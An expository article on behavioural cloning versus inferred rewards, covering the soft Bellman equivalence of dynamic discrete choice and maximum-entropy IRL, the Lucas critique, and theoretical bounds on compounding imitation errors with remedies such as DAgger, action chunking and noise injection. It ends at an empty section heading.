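# Behavioural cloning, inferred rewards and the prediction of behaviour after a change

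## Cloned policies, inferred rewards and the claim to be tested

Behavioural cloning (BC) uses supervised learning to fit a policy, a function that gives the probability of each action in each state, to recorded pairs of states and actions. The records might show what a driver, a shopper or a fleet manager did in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same records to infer a reward function, a schedule of payoffs that would make the recorded behaviour sensible. Economists have done much the same since the 1980s with dynamic discrete choice (DDC) models, which infer payoffs from the choices of people who look ahead. A cloned policy and an inferred reward can fit the same records equally well and still yield different forecasts once prices, rules or machinery change.

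Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls economics an inference culture, where the analyst wants to learn the preferences and gets the optimal policy as a by-product. Rawat calls reinforcement learning, the training of programs by reward, a control culture, where engineers usually take the objective as given and want the policy. The two fields also use the word "policy" differently. To an economist it means a tax or a regulation, which "intervention" describes less ambiguously. In machine learning it means a decision rule, a mapping from states to probabilities of actions.

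### Decision problems and clones

Both literatures describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, a distribution $\nu_0$ over starting states, and transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ earns the reward $r(s,a)$. A discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards are worth now, and the agent wants a policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ with a high expected value of $\sum_t \beta^t r(s_t,a_t)$. Economists' standard test case, which John Rust introduced in 1987, is the replacement of bus engines. The state is the wear on the engine, and each month a manager keeps the engine or pays for a new one.

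A policy and the transition probabilities together determine which states the agent visits and how often:

$$d_\pi(s) = (1-\beta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\beta^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \nu_0, \pi, P).$$

The support is the set of states and actions that the demonstrator reaches with positive probability. Write $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator's policy and $\hat\pi$ for the clone. Cloning minimises the log-loss, which splits into two parts:

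$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*},\,a\sim \pi^*}\left[-\log \hat\pi(a\mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\left[H(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)) + \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right].$$

The entropy $H$ measures the demonstrator's randomness, which no clone can reduce. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero only where the clone matches the demonstrator. With unlimited records and a flexible enough function, the clone therefore equals the demonstrator's policy in every visited state. States the demonstrator never visits add nothing to the loss, so the clone's behaviour there depends on how the fitted function happens to extrapolate. Cloning does not learn $r$, $P$ or $\beta$.

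### One choice rule from two assumptions

An agent that maximised reward exactly would, barring ties, take the same action every time it met the same state. People do not, at least as far as the records show. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out how each field deals with this, and both arrive at the same equations. With the scale of the noise set to 1, they are

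$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

$$V(s) = \log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. Substituting the expression for $Q$ into that for $V$ gives the soft Bellman equation, called "soft" because it replaces the maximum in ordinary dynamic programming with the log of a sum of exponentials. The formula for $\pi$ is the softmax rule, which economists call multinomial logit, and a policy that satisfies it is soft-optimal.

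In a DDC model the agent does not randomise at all. Each period she sees a private shock $\varepsilon(a)$ to the payoff of every action, which the analyst cannot see, and takes the action with the largest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$. Suppose the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-(x-\delta)})$. The chance that every action's total falls below $x$ is then a product:

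$$\prod_a \exp\left(-e^{-(x-\delta-Q(s,a))}\right) = \exp\left(-e^{-(x-\delta-V(s))}\right).$$

So the highest total also follows a Gumbel distribution, shifted by $V(s)$. If $\delta$ makes the shocks average zero, the mean of the highest total is $V(s)$. Similar algebra shows that the softmax rule gives each action's probability of having the highest total.

The entropy route has the agent choose a mixture of actions $q$ and collect a bonus equal to its entropy. For any mixture,

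$$\sum_a q(a)\,Q(s,a) + H(q) = V(s) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)),$$

where $\pi$ is the softmax policy. The divergence cannot fall below zero, so the softmax policy is the best mixture and $V(s)$ is its value.

Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, gives the same result without assuming that anyone likes randomness. Among the policies that match the demonstrator's discounted totals of certain features, such as distance or tolls, the analyst picks the one with the greatest entropy, because that choice requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data. The Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints become the reward weights. As Rawat and Rust show, the gradient of the likelihood that economists maximise is the difference between the demonstrator's feature totals and the model's, so the two procedures arrive at the same weights.

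*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) calls the equivalence a folk theorem and traces it to work by Stefano Ermon and colleagues in 2015. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel models, credits Mai and Jaillet (2020) with showing it for both the forward problem of choosing and the inverse problem of inferring rewards. The equivalence holds only if the shocks are additive and independent across periods given the state, and if the model uses the right kind of entropy. The entropy of whole trajectories includes the world's randomness as well as the agent's, which biases the model towards risky actions unless transitions are deterministic.

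The noise can still mean different things. In a DDC model, the shocks are real payoffs that the agent saw, so any measure of her welfare should include them, but it should not include randomness that is merely error. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why a person should care about the entropy of a policy for its own sake.

### Three changes called distribution shift

"Distribution shift" can mean different problems that need different remedies. The course notes *Inverse RL* use it for the drift caused by a clone's own mistakes, where training states come from the expert's distribution, $d_{\pi^*}$, but test states come from the clone's, $d_{\hat\pi}$. Kang and colleagues use it for a test environment whose rewards or transitions differ from those in the environment where the records were made.

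Learner-induced shift is the drift described in the course notes. $P$ and $r$ do not change, but a clone that makes an error moves into states where it has had little or no training, so errors can compound. The demonstrator's policy is still correct in all of those states, and more demonstrations there would fix the problem. A clone that matched the demonstrator throughout the support would never leave it.

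A change in dynamics alters $P$, and a change in incentives alters $r$. Either can send the agent to new states, but it also changes $Q$ and therefore the action probabilities, so the correct prediction changes even in states that the demonstrator visited often.

A two-state version of the bus problem shows how large this effect is. An engine is either good or worn. A good engine costs nothing to run and becomes worn by the next period with probability 0.2. A worn engine costs 1 per period and stays worn. Replacement costs 3 and brings a good engine next period, and $\beta$ is 0.9. Under the equations above, the manager replaces a worn engine 42 per cent of the time, and a clone with unlimited records learns that figure exactly. If a subsidy cuts the price of replacement from 3 to 2, the soft-optimal rate rises to 55 per cent. If instead the price stays at 3 but new engines become worn with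 probability 0.6, the rate falls to 28 per cent, because a new engine stays good for less time. The clone predicts 42 per cent in both cases.

The records covered both states and both actions, so the clone did not have to extrapolate to unfamiliar states. It matched the manager's original policy exactly in every state but still mispredicted behaviour under the subsidy. Adding the subsidy of 1 to the clone's log-odds of replacement does not help much. This gives 66 per cent, well above the correct 55, because the manager can also replace the engine next month at the lower price, which makes waiting more attractive. To get the correct figure, the analyst must solve the decision problem again, which requires knowing the reward.

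### What Kang and colleagues claim

Kang and colleagues briefly make the argument for inferring rewards in a remark comparing their method with imitation learning. They concede that cloning is often sufficient for reproducing an expert's actions under the same dynamics and incentives. Cloning is also the easier problem, because every solution of their inverse problem minimises the cloning loss, but not every minimiser of the cloning loss solves the inverse problem. The log-loss fixes only the differences between $Q$ values within a state, whereas recovering a reward also requires values that satisfy the Bellman equation.

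They argue that a clone has "no principled way to predict" what the expert would do if a new recommendation algorithm altered the transitions or a firm introduced monetary incentives. They call an inferred reward "a portable, mechanism-level summary of preferences", which an analyst can use in the new environment to simulate behaviour, find better policies and assess welfare.

Their reason is that a change in the environment forces the clone to extrapolate outside its training distribution. That is sometimes true, but in the two-state engine example the clone fails even without extrapolating, so the case against cloning is in one respect stronger than they suggest. Their wording also overstates how generally cloning fails. A cloned policy is what economists call a reduced-form model, which summarises behaviour without inferring preferences. Rawat and Rust point out that such models can predict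 the effects of some interventions, provided that past records contain enough variation in the intervention to treat it as one more input. For example, a clone trained on depots with different subsidies could learn how managers respond to subsidies.

Reduced-form methods have little to work with when an intervention has no close precedent. Rawat and Rust's example is the Danish tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, leaving little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and recomputed the market at other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. The calculation shows the kind of forecast the method can produce in such cases,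 but does not test whether the forecast is right.

How an analyst uses the reward depends on the change. For an incentive change $\Delta(s,a)$, Kang and colleagues attach the new payoff $\hat r + \Delta$ to each recorded transition and run offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed log and needs no explicit estimate of the dynamics $P$. For a dynamics change, they say that one must estimate $P$, model how the intervention alters it, and plan with the result. The reward alone is then not enough to predict behaviour, and any error in the new dynamics passes into the prediction.

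### Lucas, Ng and Russell

The economist Robert Lucas made the underlying argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* in 1976, against the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic programmes. He argued that the equations of such a model consist of people's optimal decision rules, which vary with the series that people have to forecast. Any change in government policy will therefore alter the equations.

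Lucas's consumption example works like an experiment on a clone. A consumer spends a fixed share $k$ of permanent income, the constant income with the same discounted value as the income she expects. Her actual income has a slowly wandering part and a transitory part, and her best forecast is a weighted average of past incomes, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ per period. An econometrician who fits consumption to current and past income will describe her well for as long as that pattern lasts. Now a government announces a permanent supplement of $\bar x$ per period. The consumer understands it and raises her spending by $k\bar x$ at once. The fitted equation, $n$ periods after the start, gives only

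$$k\bar x\left(1-\beta\lambda^{n+1}\right).$$

For instance, with $\beta=0.95$ and $\lambda=0.6$, the forecast for the first period is 43 per cent of the true response. The gap closes over time in this case, but Lucas showed that the proportional error may never vanish if the supplement grows exponentially.

The errors can be large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of investment tax credits as if firms expected every credit to be permanent. Firms that know a credit is temporary have a reason to invest before it ends. Lucas calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large for a credit that is off for five years on average and on for one, assuming a capital cost of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent a year.

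In MDP terms, both examples are changes in dynamics, because preferences stay fixed while the law governing future income or taxes changes. Lucas did not deny that the existing models forecast well over short horizons, but he held that this success had no bearing on their use for evaluating interventions. Similarly, a clone's accuracy on held-out demonstrations does not show how well it will predict behaviour after the dynamics change.

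Lucas proposed instead to work out how the decision rules themselves would respond. This makes people's responses predictable only when they and the outside observer share a view of the shocks that both must forecast, a condition that advocates of portable rewards can easily miss. If the authorities introduce a measure without warning or try to deceive people, Lucas saw no reliable way to predict the response. Even a correct reward gives the wrong forecast for an agent who has not noticed that the environment changed.

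The machine-learning version dates from 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They accepted that imitation could supply a policy, but argued that the reward "often provides a much more parsimonious description of behavior". The reward is not always the shorter description, since an unrestricted reward takes $|S||A|$ numbers to write down and an unrestricted policy takes only $|S|(|A|-1)$. It becomes shorter when the analyst assumes that it depends on a few features. With 100 levels of mileage, for example, the engine problem has 100 replacement probabilities but perhaps only two costs.

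A short description of behaviour also does not necessarily hold after a change. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) discusses the succinctness of rewards and then their transfer, but says only that the learned reward is a useful basis when the new agent's circumstances "differ mildly", for example when its problem has some additional states.

The claim that inferred rewards are portable therefore holds only if the reward is identified, well estimated and unchanged by the intervention. Identification can fail because many rewards fit the same choices, and some of them give different forecasts under new dynamics. Kang and colleagues address this by assuming an anchor action, whose reward the analyst already knows in every state. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous".

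Kang and colleagues warn that an imprecise reward makes counterfactual analyses unreliable. Their guarantee for the reward recovered by their estimator, GLADIUS, applies only on the demonstrator's support. If an intervention sends people to states that no demonstrator visited, the analyst has to extrapolate the reward, just as the user of a clone has to extrapolate the policy.

Using the sum $\hat r+\Delta$ also assumes that the payment does not change the old reward. A bonus for work that people used to do out of goodwill may change how they value the work. Even if it does not, the analyst must convert money into units of reward, and cannot estimate the conversion rate from records in which no price ever varied.

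## Theory of errors in an unchanged environment

A clone can fail even in an unchanged environment because its own mistakes lead it into unfamiliar states, a problem called learner-induced shift. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) points out that errors cascade in imitation but are independent in ordinary supervised learning, where mislabelling one photograph does not affect the next.

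Between 2010 and 2025, theorists gave very different bounds on the performance lost to such errors. Some bounds grow with the square of the number of steps in the task, some grow exponentially, and some do not grow at all. The bounds are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the actions, the policies and the data.

### The quadratic bound

The first of these results comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose that a task lasts $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the demonstrator is deterministic. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone would choose a different action from the demonstrator in the state that the demonstrator reaches at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over all steps. An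 analyst can estimate $\varepsilon$ by testing the clone on held-out demonstrations. The bound is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

We can derive it by imagining the clone and the demonstrator running side by side from the same starting state, with the same random draws in every transition.

1. Until they first disagree, they pass through the same states and pay the same costs.
2. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$, because up to that point the clone is still in a state that the demonstrator reached.
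3. After a disagreement at step $t$, the test on demonstrations gives no information about what the clone will do. In the worst case it pays 1 more than the demonstrator at each of the $T-t+1$ steps from $t$ onwards.

Multiplying the chance by the damage and adding over the steps gives

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \le T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t = T^2\varepsilon.$$

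One factor of $T$ is the number of opportunities to make a mistake, and the other is the number of steps that a mistake can affect. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the same at every step, the middle expression equals $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, which is about half the final bound.

Take a task of 100 steps and a clone that errs 1 per cent of the time on the demonstrator's path. Suppose first that no mistake can be undone, so that the clone pays 1 at the step of its first mistake and at every later step. The chance that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is $1-0.99^t$, and the expected cost is

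$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^t\right) = 100 - 99\left(1-0.99^{100}\right) \approx 37.$$

If the clone instead corrects each mistake immediately, only the mistakes themselves add to the expected cost, which is $100\times 0.01 = 1$. The clone would score 99 per cent on held-out demonstrations in both cases.

The bound here is 100, the maximum cost for any policy. It is more informative when errors are rare. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent and no way to recover from an error, the expected cost is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the cost. In much longer tasks, almost every run fails early and the growth slows to linear.

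No better bound is possible without further assumptions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but must later use its own previous prediction. By Kääriäinen's formula, an error rate of 1 per cent in training leads to about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100.

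Using the total number of steps as $T$ can overstate the harm from mistakes, because their effects do not always last until the end. Bagnell suggests treating $T$ as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can propagate or over which the agent cares about consequences. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the effective horizon is about 10 periods, however long the records are.

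### Recovery and DAgger

Ross and colleagues measure how easily the demonstrator could recover from a mistake. They let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Now consider a series of mixed policies that follow the learner for the first $t$ steps and the demonstrator for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the learner chooses a different action at that step, and then by at most $u$. Adding up the $T$ changes gives

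$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon',$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the learner's error rate in the states that the learner itself reaches. The constant $u$ can be as large as $T$ if mistakes are irreversible. If the demonstrator can get back on course within a few steps, it stays small however long the task is.

Cloning controls $\varepsilon$, the error rate in the demonstrator's states, and $\varepsilon'$ may be far higher. A demonstrator's ability to recover therefore does not help a clone whose training data contains no recoveries. Ross and colleagues found this when they cloned a near-optimal planning program that played Super Mario Bros. The planner always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The clone sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck there, because the demonstrations did not include that situation. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind did not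 help.

One remedy, forward training, fits a separate policy for each step. The analyst fits the first policy as usual, runs it for one step, hands control to the demonstrator and fits the second policy to what the demonstrator then does. Each policy trains in the states that it will actually meet, but a long task needs a great many policies. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to achieve a similar result with a single policy:

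1. Record some demonstrations and fit a clone to them.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches. In early rounds, the demonstrator may take control for a share of the steps, so that a poor policy does not fill the records with irrelevant states.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action it would choose in each of those states. Record the answers without carrying them out.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and fit a new policy to the whole set.
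5. Repeat for $N$ rounds, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The guarantee comes from the theory of online learning. In each round the learner commits to a policy and then pays a loss equal to that policy's error rate in the states it reaches. Refitting to all past data makes the average loss approach $\varepsilon_N$, the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight, provided that the loss function is strongly convex. At least one of the $N$ policies does no worse than the average, so its error rate in its own states is close to $\varepsilon_N$. Substituting this into the bound with $u$, Ross and colleagues find that one of the policies satisfies

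$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. This assumes unlimited trajectories in each round. With only a few per round, their proof requires a number of rounds proportional to $u^2T^2$.

$\varepsilon_N$ is not guaranteed to be small, because the pooled data include any odd states the early policies reached, and a simple policy may be unable to fit the demonstrator's answers in all of them. In Bagnell's summary of the result, either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard or one of the policies imitates the demonstrator well.

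DAgger also needs a demonstrator who can say what to do in states the learner chooses. A planning program or a hired driver can do this, but a ten-year log of engine replacements or supermarket purchases covers only situations that arose. Surveying the people concerned would show what they say they would do, which may differ from what they would do with their own money. For most of the records that economists use, the relevant theory is therefore about what a learner can achieve with a fixed set of demonstrations.

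### When the length of the task stops mattering

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given, so it does not determine how many demonstrations are needed to reach a given accuracy. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied the minimax version of this question, which is to find the smallest error that any method can guarantee on the hardest problem of a given size.

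Rajaraman and colleagues' result for a finite set of states supports the older view. If the demonstrator may follow a different rule at every step, the excess cost of the best method that uses only $n$ recorded demonstrations grows in proportion to $T^2/n$. They also showed that when mistakes are recoverable, a learner that can query the demonstrator does better on such problems, with an excess cost proportional to $uT/n$.

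Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the disadvantage of fixed data largely disappears when the same rule applies at every step. Let $\Pi$ be a finite set of candidate policies that contains the demonstrator's, and let $R$ be the most that a whole episode can cost. If the demonstrator is deterministic, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the clone that minimises log-loss on $n$ demonstrations satisfies

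$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*) \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

$T$ does not appear in this formula. If an analyst scores each episode only as a success or a failure, $R$ is 1, and the guarantee is the same for a task of 1,000 steps as for one of 10. If every step can add 1 to the loss, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$.

The proof avoids the quadratic growth by counting bad trajectories instead of bad steps. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the clone and the demonstrator disagree at least once during an episode. When they never disagree they pay the same cost, and otherwise the clone pays at most $R$ more, so the excess cost is at most $R\rho$. The chance of no disagreement is a sum over all possible trajectories $\tau$:

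$$1-\rho = \sum_{\tau}\nu_0(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Swapping $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ leaves this expression unchanged, so the probability of at least one disagreement is the same whether the demonstrator or the clone controls the episode. The per-step error rate lacks this symmetry, so the earlier proof had to assume the worst case after the first mistake.

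The remaining steps connect $\rho$ to the log-loss. Minimising log-loss is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of whole trajectories, because the transition probabilities are the same for every candidate policy. The squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions of trajectories sums the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities. Standard theory then limits this squared distance to about $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. For a deterministic demonstrator, $\rho$ is at most four times the squared distance, and multiplying by $R$ gives the bound.

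Suppose again that a clone errs at 1 per cent of steps in a task of 100 steps. If the errors are independent, 63 per cent of episodes contain at least one. If the clone instead errs at every step of 1 per cent of episodes and nowhere else, $\rho$ is 0.01 and the expected excess cost cannot exceed 1, even if the clone never recovers from an error. The quadratic bound is 100 in both cases because it depends only on the task length and the average error rate.

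Whether the steps share one rule or have separate rules affects the formula through $\log|\Pi|$. There are $2^{20}$ candidates for a deterministic rule that covers 20 states and two actions. In a task of 100 steps, each with a cost of up to 1, about 14,000 demonstrations are enough to guarantee an excess cost of at most 1 with 95 per cent confidence. With a separate rule for each step, there are $2^{2000}$ candidates, and the same guarantee requires about 1.1 million demonstrations. These worst-case figures are probably far above what a typical problem needs, but they show why the quadratic growth in Rajaraman and colleagues' result is compatible with the newer result, because a longer task has more rules to learn when each step has its own.

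Foster and colleagues also showed that, for some sets of policies, querying the demonstrator cannot improve on the linear growth, even when mistakes are recoverable and the learner knows the dynamics. For example, a situation might arise in one episode out of $n$ on average and then last until the end of the episode. About 37 per cent of the time, $n$ demonstrations will not include it. A clone that guesses wrongly in that situation can incur an excess cost of up to $T$ whenever it arises, so its expected excess cost per episode is of the order of $T/n$. A learner that can query the demonstrator is no more likely to encounter the situation.

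Querying can still help in particular problems. In one example from Foster and colleagues, the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern that takes many records to learn, but the second action can correct any error in the first. DAgger needs to learn only the simple correction. Foster and colleagues also note that several studies obtain better dependence on $T$ for inverse reinforcement learning when the learner knows the dynamics or can experiment in the environment. Reward inference can therefore have an advantage even in an unchanged environment, but this requires information that ordinary cloning does not use.

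### Random demonstrators and imperfect models

Soft-optimal demonstrators choose at random, at least from the analyst's point of view, so the result for deterministic demonstrators does not cover them. For random demonstrators, Foster and colleagues' bound is, up to constants,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{R\log (n)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The term $\sigma^2$ sums, over the steps, how much the long-run cost depends on which action the demonstrator happens to draw. It is zero for a deterministic demonstrator. In the worst case it is as large as $T^2$, and the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy then grows as $T^2$, even if the learner can ask questions. If no single action changes the long-run cost by more than a fixed amount, both $\sigma^2$ and the number of demonstrations grow only in proportion to $T$.

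The engine problem is of the easier kind because a manager who keeps a worn engine this month can replace it next month, so a single unusual decision has a limited effect. It also helps that a soft-optimal demonstrator takes every action with positive probability in every state she visits, so every state that a clone can reach is in the support. Learner-induced shift then leads to states with few records, but a large enough sample will include them.

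All of these guarantees assume that $\Pi$ contains the demonstrator's policy, which Bagnell considers generally far too strict. Without this assumption, the quadratic problem can return. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best candidate disagrees with the demonstrator at a fraction $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ of steps, cloning by counting disagreements can incur an excess cost of order $RT\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$, which is $T^2\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ when every step can cost 1. More data will not remove this term. They recover a bound that does not depend on $T$ only by using a stricter measure of misfit that compares whole trajectories.

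Their experiments satisfy the assumption because each clone is a neural network with the same architecture as its demonstrator. In a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, they found that longer episodes did not significantly increase the clone's shortfall after they adjusted for the scale of the rewards. This supports the theory where its conditions hold, but an analyst who clones people's behaviour cannot be as sure what form their decision rule takes.

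### Exponential error with continuous actions

A steering angle or a motor torque can take any value in a range, and a clone will almost never reproduce it exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this undermines both the quadratic bound and the newer one. In one of its examples, a learner observes a function with limited slope at $n$ random points, without noise. The learner can estimate the function to within about $1/n$ on average, but its chance of giving exactly the right value at a new point is zero. If any difference counts as a mistake, the error rate is 100 per cent and the quadratic bound is useless. The Hellinger distance has the same defect for deterministic policies, since it does not distinguish a small difference in the action from a large one.

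Rounding the actions to a grid makes exact agreement possible again, but the rounding errors can compound. A useful theory has to account for how far the clone's action is from the demonstrator's and how the environment responds to the difference.

Simchowitz and colleagues consider deterministic systems in which the next state is $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)$, where $u_t$ is now the action at step $t$ and the learner does not know $f$. They choose systems that seem safe. If two runs start from different states or receive different actions, then

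$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^t\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\|,$$

with $\rho$ below 1, so the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. This stability holds both when the system runs without feedback and when the demonstrator controls it.

Even so, they construct a family of such problems in which small training errors lead to large errors in use. Their theorem covers clones whose average action is a smooth function of the current state and whose randomness, if any, has the same distribution in every state. A learner can bring the total training error down to the order of some $\varepsilon_n$ that shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. For every method that produces such clones, however, at least one problem in the family gives an excess cost of the order of

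$$\min\left\{1.05^T\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit the slope and curvature of the clone's policy. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. In the quadratic bound, the corresponding multiplier on the total training error $T\varepsilon$ is only $T$.

Two one-dimensional systems show how a clone can destabilise a stable system. In system A, the next state is $0.5x+u$, and the demonstrator uses $u=-0.7x$. In system B, the control has the opposite effect, so the next state is $0.5x-u$, and the demonstrator uses $u=0.7x$. Left alone, either system halves any deviation at each step, and either demonstrator reduces it to a fifth of its size. But a clone that applies A's rule in system B multiplies the deviation by 1.2 at each step, so an initial error of 0.001 grows to about 9 after 50 steps. If every demonstration starts at zero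 and stays there, the records do not show which system the learner is in.

A clone could avoid destabilising the system by doing nothing, so Simchowitz and colleagues use a construction based on two-dimensional systems in which doing nothing would imitate the demonstrator badly. The clone must therefore respond to the state in some way, and any smooth response that fits the records destabilises one of the possible systems. When they simulated a hard system of this kind, sending no control signal eventually led to smaller errors than any of the learned policies did.

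Their theorem applies to any method, including inverse reinforcement learning and offline reinforcement learning, that learns only from the recorded demonstrations and produces a smooth policy of the kind described. It holds even when the learner knows the cost function, so a correct reward does not by itself protect against learner-induced shift. Knowing the dynamics does protect against it, because the learner can then restrict itself to policies that keep the true system stable.

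The table compares the main results for fixed demonstrations. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, and its results apply when the loss at each step is at most 1.

| Actions and demonstrator | Further assumptions | Growth of excess cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete, deterministic | Error rate $\varepsilon$ on the demonstrator's states | Up to $T^2\varepsilon$ | Ross and Bagnell |
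| Discrete, deterministic | $n$ demonstrations, separate rule for each step | $T^2/n$ | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| Discrete, deterministic | $n$ demonstrations, shared rule within the candidate set | $T/n$ | Foster and colleagues |
| Discrete, random | $n$ demonstrations, shared rule within the candidate set | Up to $T/\sqrt{n}$ | Foster and colleagues |
| Continuous, deterministic | Unknown stable dynamics, smooth clone | At least $1.05^T$ times the training error in the worst case, up to a ceiling | Simchowitz and colleagues |

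The exponential result shows that hard problems exist, but cloning may still work well in many continuous tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning has limited compounding error if the demonstrator keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread out enough over the surrounding states. In the example with systems A and B, a few demonstrations that started away from zero would have revealed the right response.

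If the system is unstable without feedback, some problems lead to exponential error for every method that relies on the demonstrator's ordinary trajectories, whatever form the policy takes. To avoid this, a learner must know more about the system or obtain different data.

### Action chunking and deliberate noise

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that two practices roboticists already used can each prevent errors from growing exponentially.

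With action chunking, the policy observes the state, plans the next $\ell$ actions and carries them all out before observing the state again. Control engineers usually advise against acting without feedback, but in a stable system the pause allows errors to fade. Consider the clone that applies A's rule in system B. If it reacts at every step, a deviation $x$ becomes $1.2x$, then $1.44x$, and so on. Now let it plan two actions at a time, under the false belief that it is in system A. It expects its first action, $-0.7x$, to change the state to $-0.2x$, so it plans $0.14x$ as its second action. In system B the deviation first grows to $1.2x$, but then becomes

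$$0.5(1.2x)-0.14x = 0.46x.$$

The clone still gets the direction of the control wrong, yet the deviation falls by more than half every two steps. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if the true system is stable without feedback, and the policy would be stable in the system it implicitly assumes, then long enough chunks make the policy stable in the true system, even if the assumed system is quite different. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe stability and the slope of the policy. The clone's total squared deviation from the demonstrator's trajectory is then at most a constant times its squared training error, regardless of $T$.

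Under the theory, chunking gives no protection if the policy predicts several actions but carries out only the first before observing again. The policy must carry out the whole chunk. Chunking also depends on the system being stable without feedback, and Zhang and colleagues found that it made performance much worse in a simulated running task without this stability.

For unstable systems, they propose changing how the data are collected. The analyst adds random noise to the demonstrator's actions before they reach the system, but records the action the demonstrator intended in each state. The resulting trajectories show how the demonstrator corrects deviations. In systems A and B, the noise would push the state away from zero, and the analyst could immediately tell from the demonstrator's response whether the right rule is $-0.7x$ or $0.7x$.

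The noise and the clone's errors both enter the system through the actions, so the noise produces the most data in the directions where those errors would grow fastest, and it need not explore every direction equally. Zhang and colleagues show that if the demonstrator keeps the system stable and both the system and the policies are smooth, the total squared deviation is at most of the order of $T$ times the squared training error. Their theorem uses an equal mixture of noisy and ordinary demonstrations. With noisy demonstrations alone, the data can drift away from the path the demonstrator normally follows, which leaves an error that more data of the same kind may not remove.

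With this method, unlike DAgger, the analyst collects all the data at once and never has to run a half-trained policy. It still requires a demonstrator willing to perform while someone interferes with the controls. An analyst who has only historical records must hope that they already include enough disturbances from accidents and ordinary variation.

### The missing change of environment

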